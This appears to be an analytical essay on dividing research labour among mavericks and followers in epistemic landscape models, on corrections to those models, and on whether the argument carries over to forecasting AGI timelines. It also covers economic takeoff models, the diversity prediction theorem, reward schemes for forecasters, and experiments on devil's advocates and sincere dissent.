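A realistic map would need many dimensions, but Weisberg and Muldoon use a flat grid of 101 by 101 points, or 10,201 approaches, whose opposite edges join up. Two smooth hills rise from a plain where there is nothing important to discover. The scientists start at random places on the plain and can't see the hills. In each cycle they can move to a neighbouring point, where they learn its height immediately, at no cost and without error. They follow one of three rules:

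- A control ignores everyone else. It steps forward and keeps going if the ground rises. If the ground falls, it steps back and picks a new direction at random. On flat ground it has a 2% chance in each cycle of setting off in a random direction.
- A follower checks which of the eight neighbouring points anyone has already visited. If one of these is higher than its own position, it moves there. Otherwise it moves to an unvisited neighbour, or stops if there are none.
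- A maverick prefers neighbouring points that nobody has visited, and moves to one of them at random as long as its last step didn't take it downhill. If every neighbour has had a visitor, it moves to a higher one or stops. After a downhill step, it goes back and picks a new direction.

Weisberg and Muldoon recorded how often each group found both summits, and how quickly. Ten mavericks found both in 99% of runs, taking 80 cycles on average. Ten controls succeeded in 95% of runs but took 6,075 cycles on average. Ten followers never found both summits, and 200 followers did so in only 12% of runs.

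They also measured "epistemic progress", the share of points on the two hills that anyone had visited. 400 followers reached 0.17 and then stopped improving, while 400 mavericks reached 0.90 within 200 cycles.

When Weisberg and Muldoon added ten mavericks to 400 followers, the explored share rose from 0.17 to 0.28. With 100 followers, it rose from 0.07 to 0.15. They reported these as increases of 165% and 214%, but those figures are the new share as a percentage of the old one. The actual increases are 65% and 114%, or 11 and 8 percentage points.

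The ten mavericks added slightly more to the larger group of followers, and Weisberg and Muldoon took this as evidence that mavericks stimulate followers by helping them "get unstuck" and leading them to the hills. But ten mavericks alone on the map explored 12% of the hills in the same 500 cycles, which is more than they added to either group, so the followers need not have found anything extra.

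Even in the original results, an all-maverick community explored the hills best. Weisberg and Muldoon recommended a mixed one only after adding an assumption from outside the model, that mavericks cost more than followers because they can't borrow colleagues' techniques and equipment. This is plausible, but the difference in cost would have to be large. Interpolating between the results for 10 and 100 mavericks suggests that fewer than 40 mavericks alone could match 400 followers and 10 mavericks, so the mixed community would be cheaper only if a maverick cost more than about 14 times as much as a follower. This calculation ignores the routine work of filling in details, for which Weisberg and Muldoon also valued followers.

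### Two mistakes in the code

In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015), Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson noticed that the controls did surprisingly badly. For comparison, they simulated ten agents that wander across the plain at random and climb any hill they reach. These found both summits in 249 steps on average, about 24 times faster than the controls. The wanderers could see which way was uphill, but that advantage was too small to explain such a large gap.

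The program did not match the published rule. According to the article, controls should cross the plain in fairly straight lines. In the code, a control on flat ground took a step in a random direction 2% of the time and otherwise stood still. Alexander and colleagues call these agents "lethargic random walkers". Mavericks moved in every cycle, so comparing them with these controls was a poor test of the two strategies.

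The followers' problem came from one wrong comparison sign in the code. They were supposed to move to a visited neighbour only if it was higher, but the code also let them move if it was equally high. A lone follower on the plain would step onto a new point, where its only visited neighbour was the point it had just left. Both points had a height of zero, so it would step back and repeat the same two moves forever. Only followers that started near a hill had much chance of climbing it.

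Alexander and colleagues corrected both rules and reran the simulations. The average times in the table cover only runs in which the group found both summits.

| Ten agents | Found both summits, 2009 | Average time, 2009 | Found both summits, corrected | Average time, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

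With the errors corrected, controls, which ignore everybody else, did best of the three strategies. In groups of 100, they explored 67% of the hills within 200 steps, compared with 37% for mavericks and 23% for followers. The mavericks did worse than in 2009, when a group of 100 explored 55% in the same number of steps. Alexander and colleagues report errors only in the control and follower rules, so this drop presumably comes from some other difference between the two programs.

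To find out whether mavericks stimulate followers, they counted the two groups' discoveries separately. A hundred followers explored 23% of the hills alone and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them, so all the community's improvement came from the mavericks' own discoveries. The followers even seemed to hinder the mavericks, as the 50 mavericks explored 19% of the hills alongside 100 followers but only 12% alongside 400.

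Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2018), in *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded*, rewrote the model in another programming language, a standard way to check that a result doesn't come from a software fault. They kept the follower rule from the original code, including its faulty sign, and got much the same results as Weisberg and Muldoon. Because this kind of replication reuses the original instructions, it can confirm that a computer carried them out correctly but can't detect a mistake in them.

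They then tested two revised rules for followers. Followers that moved only to higher visited points explored about ten times as efficiently as the originals. Followers that could also move to equally high points, but never back to their own, explored about fifteen times as efficiently. The choice of rule mattered most when mavericks made up 15% of the community or less, the kind of mixture Weisberg and Muldoon had recommended.

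Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto still think that mavericks lead followers to better research approaches. But their graphs of mixed communities show the combined progress of mavericks and followers, which would rise with more mavericks whether or not the followers benefited. The separate counts are a better test, and they show no benefit to followers.

### Different projects and different ways of choosing them

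Alexander and colleagues point out that "division of cognitive labour" can mean either that people work on different projects, which they call epistemic coordination, or that people choose their projects in different ways, which is cognitive diversity.

A community can coordinate without cognitive diversity. Kitcher's prize-seeking chemists, for example, split between two methods even though they all reason the same way. Weisberg and Muldoon wanted to show the stronger claim that a community benefits from having different kinds of scientist.

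As a counterexample, Alexander and colleagues built a community of identical scientists who move like a flock of birds. Each one turns away from any colleague who comes too close and otherwise heads the same way as its neighbours. In the version that keeps its members furthest apart, half of the groups of 100 found both summits within 37 steps, whereas mavericks typically needed 54. The comparison slightly favours the flock, because at each step on a hill its members have a small chance of guessing the way to the top. Still, it shows that a community can spread out well without a special class of mavericks if its members keep some distance from each other.

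In a real field, showing everyone which projects are neglected and rewarding work on them may be enough to get people onto those projects. Recruiting people who are contrary by temperament is a different policy and needs its own evidence.

### Explorers and extractors

The original followers are also an odd way to represent cautious scientists. They often visit points that others have already visited, and second visits don't count in Weisberg and Muldoon's measure. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, argued that mavericks did better in the model because of implausible modelling choices like this one. Real scientists may stay close to their colleagues' work, but they have little reason to repeat it exactly if the results are already available.

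In Thoma's model, everyone avoids visited points where possible. Explorers move as far as they can from other people's work. Extractors look for the best result someone else has found and move to the nearest untried point. Thoma also gives more credit for discoveries higher up the hills, whereas the epistemic progress measure counts every point on a hill equally.

The outcome depends on how far scientists can see and move in one round. The table shows how much of the total importance groups of forty scientists had discovered after 150 rounds, according to an earlier draft, *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science* (2013).

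| How far scientists can see and move | All explorers | Mixed group | All extractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring points only | 67% | 60% (half explorers) | 30% |
| Up to ten points away | 58% | 93% (40% explorers) | 85% |

When scientists can move only to neighbouring points, explorers leave long trails of visited ground that extractors can't easily cross, so many extractors get stuck on the plain. When scientists have a range of ten, extractors can jump over the trails, and the two types complement each other. Explorers find the hills, extractors gather near the summits and work outwards, and the explorers move on.

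This is the division of labour that Weisberg and Muldoon had hoped to show. But according to the abstract of Thoma's 2014 preprint, it helps only if scientists are not too inflexible in choosing new topics or too ignorant of work unlike their own.

Thoma argues that real scientists usually meet this condition. If a round lasts a month, a scientist who sees only neighbouring points doesn't know about work she could be doing herself in two months. That is a good reason to reject the shortest range, but it doesn't show that a range of ten is realistic. The fencing-in may also be an artefact of the flat map, since a map with more dimensions would offer more ways around a trail.

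Too much reach causes a different problem. When scientists could move anywhere on the map, all the extractors moved to the best hill anyone had found and abandoned the other. After 300 rounds, the best mixed group with unlimited range had discovered 79% of the total importance, while groups with a range of ten had found nearly all of it.

In these successful mixed groups, at a range of ten, explorers make less important discoveries on average than extractors, because extractors take over the best areas soon after explorers find them. A scientist who cared only about making important discoveries would therefore choose to be an extractor. Thoma suggests that the extra prestige and funding for novel work might keep enough people exploring.

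### Problems with dead ends

Anyone who keeps climbing a smooth hill will reach the top. But real research has dead ends, where no small change improves an approach even though a very different approach would be much better. In the landscape, these dead ends are minor peaks, and a landscape with many of them is called rugged.

Alexander and colleagues studied rugged landscapes with the NK model from biology. Each scientist has N beliefs, each either held or rejected, and the value of each belief depends on K others. When K is zero, a scientist can improve the beliefs one by one. When K is large, changing one belief affects the value of many others, so a scientist can easily get stuck.

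They compared scientists who worked alone with communities in which everyone copied any change that had helped a colleague. When each set of beliefs had a random value, copying made almost no difference, because a change that helps one scientist may be useless to another with different beliefs. When similar sets of beliefs had similar values, communities that copied improved much faster. In one typical case, they needed about 250 steps to do slightly better than lone scientists did in nearly 1,000.

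Alexander and colleagues conclude that the value of learning from others depends on the shape of the landscape, which scientists don't know in advance. These simulations show that following others can be useless on hard problems, but none of them included mavericks, so they don't show whether avoiding others' approaches would be any better.

Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of Cognitive Diversity in Science*, tested that more directly. He began with the original smooth map and made agents wait ten steps at each unvisited point they entered. He scored communities by the average height of their members after 200 steps, because counting newly visited points favours agents designed to seek them. An equal mix of mavericks and followers now did better than mavericks alone. Weisberg and Muldoon's guess about costs can therefore be right, although corrected controls did slightly better than mavericks when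 mixed with followers.

Pöyhönen then built a new model in which fifty scientists can all see each other's results. A scientist whose latest step has led downhill can either search nearby or walk towards a more successful colleague. It walks if the height it would gain, divided by the length of the walk, exceeds its personal threshold. Social learners have low thresholds, so they will walk a long way for a modest gain. A typical individual learner on the plain will walk towards a colleague on the highest summit only if that colleague is less than ten steps away. Work at any point gradually uses up what there is to discover there, so a community can't succeed for long by putting everyone on one summit.

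The mixture of scientists hardly mattered on smooth hills. On rugged ones, individual learners often got stuck on minor bumps. Social learners escaped by walking through low ground towards someone else's success, but they tended to go to the same hill together. Once they had exhausted it, nobody knew where the other hill was, and they often didn't find it within 1,000 rounds.

Replacing ten of the fifty social learners with individual learners largely solved this problem. At least one of the ten was usually still working on the neglected hill, and the others could join that learner once they had exhausted their own. Communities did best with 10–20% individual learners. Above 20%, the extra individual learners mostly got stuck.

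The mixed community clearly pulled ahead only after about 500 rounds, when the first hill was nearly exhausted. Pöyhönen stopped another set of simulations at 400 rounds. By then, social learners had collected 14.6% of what was available on the landscape, compared with 12.8% for a community with a wide spread of thresholds and 7.4% for individual learners. Someone judging the field at that point would have seen no reason to keep the individualists.

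The problem also has to be moderately hard. If a few scientists can exhaust a hill quickly, they don't need much help from the rest of the community. On extremely rugged ground, nobody makes much progress, and finding anything important is mostly luck.

Pöyhönen calls the useful minority mavericks, but they behave more like Weisberg and Muldoon's controls. They mostly ignore what others are doing rather than avoid popular approaches, so some of them stay in areas the majority has overlooked. They can help the majority only because the majority is watching them.

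### Variety without mavericks

Later models include other ways to keep a community from settling too early. *Better than Best* (Wu 2023) compares groups whose members always copy the best solution they know of with groups whose members copy a randomly chosen solution that is better than their own. The second kind of group can end up doing better. According to a conference abstract for the paper, members of such a group keep several solutions in use for a while and can test them properly, whereas always copying the best may lock everyone into a mediocre one. All the members of a group follow the same rule, so the useful variety again comes about without special individuals.

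Scientists may also differ in what they count as a good result. In *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, Michelini and Osorio (2025) give the example of climate modellers, some of whom want to predict global averages while others want to simulate one region. In their main simulations, thirty scientists choose among approaches with ten components, each with two options. The scientists disagree about the value of some components, and each looks for an approach that is good by her own standards.

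These communities did well when everybody talked to everybody and reported all the approaches they had tried, including those they had rejected, because an approach that was worthless to one scientist was sometimes useful to another. Under these conditions, communities that disagreed about roughly 30% or more of the individual scores did better than communities with shared standards. Much of this benefit disappeared when scientists talked to only two neighbours and reported only their favourite approach, because useful discoveries never reached the people who would have valued them.

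The 30% figure changes with the difficulty of the problem and the number of rival standards. Michelini and Osorio also measure success by how satisfied scientists are on average with their own approaches. This measure is reasonable for climate modellers with different aims, but it differs from the goal of getting a whole community to agree on one correct answer.

### What survives the corrections

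The claim that mavericks stimulate followers fails in the model that introduced it. There is better support for a related claim, that a minority can find a valuable area or keep it open until the majority is ready to use it, because Thoma and Pöyhönen reached it with different rules. This requires more than one area worth finding, and the majority must be able to see what the minority has found and switch to it. In Pöyhönen's model, the problem must also be hard enough for the majority to miss something, and the community must keep its minority long enough to benefit.

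Both models contain two hills, so a crowd that gathers on one always leaves something valuable for others to find. This design assumes part of the case for a minority. If there were only one hill, people who stayed away from it would mostly be wasting their time. The models show what a minority can do when the majority has missed something important, but not how often that happens.

The models also differ on how large the minority should be. Pöyhönen's best share was 10–20%, while Thoma's best mixtures at a range of ten had 30–50% explorers for most of the run. Thoma found that the exact share mattered little as long as the group wasn't almost all one type, much as in Kitcher's simpler model.

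Nobody has measured a real epistemic landscape. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) includes the objection that modellers choose the landscape's shape more or less arbitrarily, which makes it hard to apply their results to real science. Pöyhönen accepts much of this and treats such models as thought experiments run on a computer. *An Agent-based Model of Citation Behavior* (2025) uses more real data, replacing the grid with a citation network from research on exosomes, the tiny packages that cells release. But it studies how scientists accumulate citations, and a paper can be highly cited without being right.

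All the landscapes described here also contain every approach from the start. The philosopher Rogier De Langhe has modelled communities that must divide limited labour between creating new theories and developing existing ones. Such a community has another reason not to put everyone on its current best theory, because nobody would be working on a replacement.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that scientists always see the true height of the point they are on. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) drops this assumption. Its simulated scientists build theories from experiments and tend to adopt those that look successful. Because the modellers created the simulated world, they can check whether the community's consensus matches it.

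Alexander and colleagues had considered a simpler kind of error, in which a scientist visits a summit, wrongly concludes that nothing is there, and publishes the result. Weisberg and Muldoon's mavericks might then miss the summit for a very long time, because they avoid places that others have tried. Du Toit, the geologist who kept working on continental drift, did the opposite. In a field that may have rejected a good idea too early, the most useful dissenter could be someone who goes back to it, which a maverick in the 2009 model tries not to do.

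## Does the argument carry over from research to forecasting a date?

Kitcher's chemists will recognise the structure of the molecule when one of them finds it, and then the whole community has it. But nobody in 2026 can check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2040, and by the time somebody can, the field will no longer need it. Even then, it may be unclear whether the forecast was a good one. If AGI arrived in 2031, a forecaster whose median was 2040 but who gave a 20% chance of arrival by 2031 could fairly say that something unlikely had happened.

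The two communities also use their results differently. The chemists succeed if either method does. People who rely on AGI forecasts have to plan before anyone knows who is right. They must therefore weigh the forecasts against each other, and a correct forecast doesn't help them if they ignore it.

Applying Kitcher's model to forecasting requires deciding what counts as an approach, a worker and a success. The most literal choice, treating each date as an approach and each person who predicts it as a worker, would leave no labour to divide because the return function would be flat. A tenth person predicting 2040 doesn't make AGI any more likely to arrive then, whereas a tenth chemist working with X-rays makes it more likely that X-rays will reveal the structure.

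It makes more sense to treat forecasting methods as the approaches. Each worker then develops a method, which succeeds if it yields a model that correctly predicts what happens on the way to AGI and identifies what the date depends on. People can check some of that before AGI arrives.

### Dividing the labour over methods

Forecasters already use several methods. The AI Futures Project extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. Others estimate how much computing power AGI needs and when developers will have it. Economists model the bottlenecks that might slow AI progress, and some forecasters reason from the history of earlier technologies.

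Work on a method can change its results substantially. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) moved the team's median for the full automation of coding later by three to five years. This change came more from improvements to the model, mainly in how it treats AI's contribution to AI research, than from new evidence. The same post traces the computing-power method from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated the computing power needed to train something like a human brain and arrived at a median of 2050. Tom Davidson then added the effect of AI on its own development and got 2040. With newer data, Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

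Different methods can also go wrong for different reasons. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* recalls a 2013 prediction by Frey and Osborne that computerisation would depend on programmers' ability to plan explicitly for every contingency. Machine learning later overturned this prediction. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil had instead estimated the brain's computing power, assumed that computers would keep improving at their usual rate, and forecast human-level AI in 2029. His method had its own weak points, but it did not depend on guessing how programmers would write AI.

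There are also good objections to applying the argument to forecasting. The first is that nobody can tell whether a forecasting method is getting better, so forecasters may have to change their minds in a way that a chemist who has found the structure of a molecule does not. In December 2025 Kokotajlo felt that full automation of coding was less than five years away, but he decided his intuition was probably wrong and moved towards the improved model's later date. Eleven months later he and his colleagues expected something more advanced, a superhuman AI researcher, in 2027.

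Unlike Kitcher's chemists, forecasters can also use several methods at once. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, used all but the first of these methods in a single essay. He put the world's wages for work that can be done remotely at roughly $20 trillion a year, and asked when Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would earn that much. He compared AI with the internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since, after inflation. He calculated when AI hardware might exceed the combined computing power of all human brains. He also argued that shortages of real-world data and of computing power for experiments would slow AI research. His median forecast was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years.

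But Erdil's essay also shows that a quick version of a method can leave the date very uncertain. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach his threshold in seven or eight years. If it kept growing in a straight line, as it had since early 2023, it would take centuries. Erdil chose a curve in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% with each doubling. Somebody who spent two years studying how growth slowed in dozens of earlier industries could probably choose a better curve, but one person is unlikely to do that much work for every method.

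A third problem is that methods with different names may share most of their assumptions. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident when the AI Futures Project's three ways of setting its threshold for automated coding gave similar dates in 2026. But all three feed into the same model, so a mistake elsewhere in that model would affect all three dates.

Kitcher's argument carries over in a weaker form. Extra work can improve a forecasting method, and a field that develops only one method is exposed to that method's flaws. But nobody can calculate the best division of labour, because that requires return functions nobody can observe. Some division happens anyway because people have different training. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two professions remain far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground, and suggests that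 they start from different beliefs.

### What a slow-takeoff model offers besides a date

Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) presents one of the most detailed models on the slow side of the debate. In the model, production consists of many tasks, each of which either a machine or a person can do. Every task is essential, so the scarcest ones, which they call "weak links", limit total output.

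How tightly the weak links bind depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose AI became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of the economy, while everything else stayed the same. Output would then be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so at that value infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. If AI made all cognitive labour infinitely productive, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by just under 20%. With σ at 0.75, output would more than triple. Two people who disagree about what AGI would do to the economy may therefore disagree mostly about σ, which economists can try to measure.

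That calculation holds the set of automated tasks fixed. In the full model, better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research, which then produces better machines. Jones and Tonetti fit this loop to historical data and project two futures from it. They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

| | AI continues past automation | The whole economy improves like the computer industry |
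|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 percentage points a year | 9.5 percentage points a year |
| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Explosive growth | Not within the next 75 years | Before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

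The model gives no date for AGI, but it does identify something to watch. Growth eventually explodes, as long as no task is permanently closed to machines, if this ratio stays above 1:

(0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3%

Here 0.5% is how fast people themselves become more productive each year, 3% is the economy's initial growth rate, and the automation rate is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The ratio is about 1 in the first future and 2 in the second. An automation rate of about 1.75% separates the two outcomes, so someone who tracked automation could learn, well before growth took off, which future was more likely. Growth figures alone are less informative, because in the first future growth looks the same for 75 years whether or not machines will eventually do every task.

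The measurement of automation is the weakest part. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". For private business, they estimated that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. When they halved the automation rate, that minimum fell to 0.1. A researcher testing the slow-takeoff view could start by measuring automation properly.

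In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey objects that little in the model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. This is a serious objection if AGI would differ in kind from earlier automation. But the model can still inform people who are sure that AGI is near. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who don't worry much about AI expect AGI soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world. Cotra proposes asking how fast fields such as batteries and robotics would advance once AI could do all their intellectual work, measured in years of ordinary progress per calendar year. Jones and Tonetti's weak links are one reason the answer might be low.

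Their approach also gives safety researchers something they can act on whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2050. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing some of its dangers forward, because damage to one link can cause great harm. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

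The economists Moll and Imas (2026) also take the slow view in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way but think economic growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. It would require five assumptions to hold together, including fast automation across the whole economy and enough buyers for what it produces. They have publicly bet that real American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet will have a clear result, but they would win it in either of Jones and Tonetti's futures, so winning would count only against people who expect much faster growth.

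### When an outlier improves the average

A field might ignore all these models and simply average everyone's dates. The diversity prediction theorem, associated with the social scientist Scott Page, describes when an unusual forecast would help:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three forecasters predict AGI in 2028, 2030 and 2032, and a fourth then predicts 2042. The average forecast moves from 2030 to 2033.

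| True date | Forecasts | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 2028, 2030, 2032 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 2032 | 2028, 2030, 2032, 2042 | 30 | 29 | 1 |
| 2029 | 2028, 2030, 2032 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 2029 | 2028, 2030, 2032, 2042 | 45 | 29 | 16 |

The fourth forecaster adds the same amount of variance whether AGI arrives in 2032 or 2029. If it arrives in 2032, the group was too early and the late forecast reduces the error. If it arrives in 2029, the group was already slightly too late and the late forecast makes the average much worse. An outlier helps the average only when it offsets the group's error, so the forecast of 2042 helps only if AGI arrives after the middle of 2031.

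The outlier can also overshoot. If the true date is 2032, a fourth forecast of 2038 would make the average exactly right, but one of 2050 would raise its squared error from 4 to 9. Adding 2042, or any later date, moves the median by only one year, so an outlier affects the median's accuracy less, whether the outlier is right or wrong.

According to *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), the theorem guarantees only that a group's average forecast is never worse than its members' forecasts are on average. The average may still be worse than most of them. The theorem doesn't prove that more diversity reduces the group's error, although *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that some treat it as proof of this. The equation is true of any set of numbers, and *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) points out that it is equivalent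 to the definition of variance. Raising the variance may also raise the average squared error, since a forecast far from the others is usually far from the truth as well. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes this objection and gives an example in which diversity rises more than threefold and the squared error more than fortyfold.

For AGI, the theorem therefore gives no general reason to recruit people who forecast late dates. If the field knew that its average date was too early, it could move it later. The recent record suggests the opposite error, since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had expected too little progress over the previous 18 months. The theorem does give a reason to include forecasters whose mistakes have different causes, because their errors are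 more likely to cancel out. This again favours people who use different methods over people who merely pick different dates.

### Rewarding people who are right when most are wrong

Even if a field wants this kind of variety, forecasters may have little reason to supply it. *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (Mann and Helbing, 2016) models a large group predicting a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a company's profits will rise. The outcome depends on many independent factors, some more important than others. Each person can watch only one factor and votes for the outcome it suggests, and the majority vote is the group's prediction. Over many rounds, people copy those who earn more.

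Mann and Helbing compared three ways of paying them:

- With a fixed reward for every correct vote, almost everyone ends up watching the most important factor.
- With a fixed sum shared equally among all who voted correctly, people spread out over the most important tenth of the factors and ignore the rest. When there are 10,000 factors, the group is right about 65% of the time. It would do better, at about 80%, if people simply spread themselves evenly over all the factors.
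- With a reward only for those who vote correctly when most people are wrong, the group is right almost every time, even with 10,000 factors.

The third scheme works because a wrong majority is a sign that too few people are watching some of the factors. The people watching those factors get the reward, and others copy them until the number of people watching each factor is proportional to its importance.

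The second scheme, which shares the credit equally among everyone who was right, closely resembles the prize that Kitcher's egoists compete for. In his model that prize divided the chemists almost perfectly. But the chemists need only one method to work, whereas Mann and Helbing's group has to add up many small pieces of evidence, most of which are little use to anyone on their own. Forecasting AGI looks more like the group's problem, so the second scheme may leave a lot of useful evidence unexamined.

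The result depends on judging each prediction after the event, and Mann and Helbing exclude questions whose answers never become known. The date of AGI will eventually become known, but only once and too late for people to learn from the rewards. A funder could usefully reward accurate minority forecasts on questions that resolve sooner, such as economic growth in 2030 or the revenue of AI companies next year. These questions could still miss disagreements like the one between Lifland and Erdil.

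Even in theory, nobody earns anything under the scheme once attention is perfectly divided, because the majority is then always right. A funder who wanted to keep the group together would have to pay it in some other way.

Rewarding people merely for disagreeing would be worse. *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (2022) studies a related scheme that gives smaller rewards for choices that are already popular. It finds that the scheme can make a group more accurate, but only if the reward still depends on being right. Otherwise people have an incentive to state an opinion that nobody else holds, whether or not it is accurate. The paper notes that political pundits rarely have to make specific predictions that could prove false. A forecaster known only for doubting that AGI is near could similarly go decades without having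 to make one.

### One forecaster with a broad distribution

Perhaps a field doesn't need mavericks if its ordinary forecasters are uncertain enough. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. A forecaster like this already takes early, middle and late dates seriously. If a planner only wants to know the chance that AGI will arrive after 2040, one well-calibrated person is enough, and would help more than several people who are each certain of a different year.

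But a forecaster can assign a probability to a possibility without explaining it. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland arrived at those figures by moving the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages that it leaves out, and by moving the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. These adjustments are sensible, but a forecaster can make them without working out what would hold AI up for sixty years, what the world would look like in 2035 if that were happening, or which safety work would then have been worth doing.

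The same thing can happen with early dates. The team's most aggressive forecast had treated the speed-up that the team later inferred from METR's report as possible but unlikely. When the evidence came, Lifland and colleagues had no ready explanation for the speed-up. They looked for reasons why their model had been wrong but could not reach strong conclusions. If somebody had spent the previous year working out how such a speed-up might happen, the team could have started from that person's model.

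That person wouldn't have needed to believe that the speed-up was likely, and a long-timeline modeller doesn't need to be sure of a late date. Erdil had a broad distribution when he made his case for multi-decade timelines, but he still developed the late part of it. He gave about a 30% chance of full automation of remote work within ten years, and about a 10% chance that AI research would speed up tenfold for at least a few months without much more computing power. He described his arguments against a software-only singularity as "not very strong".

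The objection therefore works against the idea that a field needs people who are certain of an unusual date, but it doesn't show that anybody will study unlikely scenarios. If all forecasters hold the same broad distribution and each studies the scenario they think most likely, they will all study the same one, just as Kitcher's chemists all chose phlogiston when the odds favoured it by 51 to 49.

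## What do studies of real groups and sciences show about dissenters?

If every forecaster studies the same scenario, the field could ask one of them to argue for a different scenario. Many organisations similarly appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's preferred option whether or not they believe the argument. The Catholic Church created the role in 1587 to test the case for making someone a saint. Psychologists have compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagree, and the sincere dissenters have mostly done better.

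### Sincere dissent and role-play

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two of these experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four sat at a partitioned table and used computers to discuss how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. The participants all favoured a low sum. They didn't know that the messages from the rest of the group were scripted. In some groups, everyone else seemed to agree with the participant. In others, one member argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases.

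The participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most ideas of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in favour of their original position, as if the exercise had helped convince them that they were right.

A follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), compared a sincere dissenter with devil's advocates whose real opinion the group either knew or didn't know. One advocate believed what she was arguing, and everybody knew it. After discussing a management problem for eight rounds, participants suggested as many solutions as they could. They produced more solutions, and more creative ones, after hearing the sincere dissenter. All the devil's advocates had much the same effect, including the one who believed her own argument. Nemeth suggests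 that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part, because they can't change that person's mind.

Nemeth measured the number and quality of people's ideas, not whether anyone reached a correct answer. Her article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The closest thing to one is a German study, *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002). Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and measured how far each group sought information that supported the option it already favoured. In some groups everyone started with the same preference, while others had a real minority. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search, and differences in confidence helped explain why.

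Role-played dissent may still be better than none. Reviews from the 1990s found that devil's advocates improved group decisions. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey) found that groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less likely to keep putting money into a losing course of action.

Nemeth gave her sincere dissenters and devil's advocates the same script, so her results show only how listeners react, not whether sincere dissenters think of better arguments. A field can get a slow-takeoff model by paying someone who doesn't expect a slow takeoff to build it, although colleagues may find the model easier to dismiss if they know its builder doesn't expect one.

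### Can a dissenter help by being wrong?

Nemeth believes that dissent improves the majority's thinking even when the dissenter is mistaken. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested this idea in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), using a task that had a right answer. They asked 447 students, in groups of three, to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad, while the others each had four good and six bad.

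No student in the main groups saw the full list. Each saw all the good points of the three weaker candidates but only two of their six bad points. Each also saw three good points and three bad ones for the best candidate. Most students therefore preferred a weaker candidate, and the group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. After faults with the video recordings, 135 groups remained.

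| Group before the discussion | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All three preferred the same weaker candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but all preferred weaker candidates | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody started with the right answer, but it helped much more when somebody did. The 26% success rate is about what a group would achieve by choosing one of the four names at random. It is higher than 7% only because the information had led the unanimous groups towards a wrong answer.

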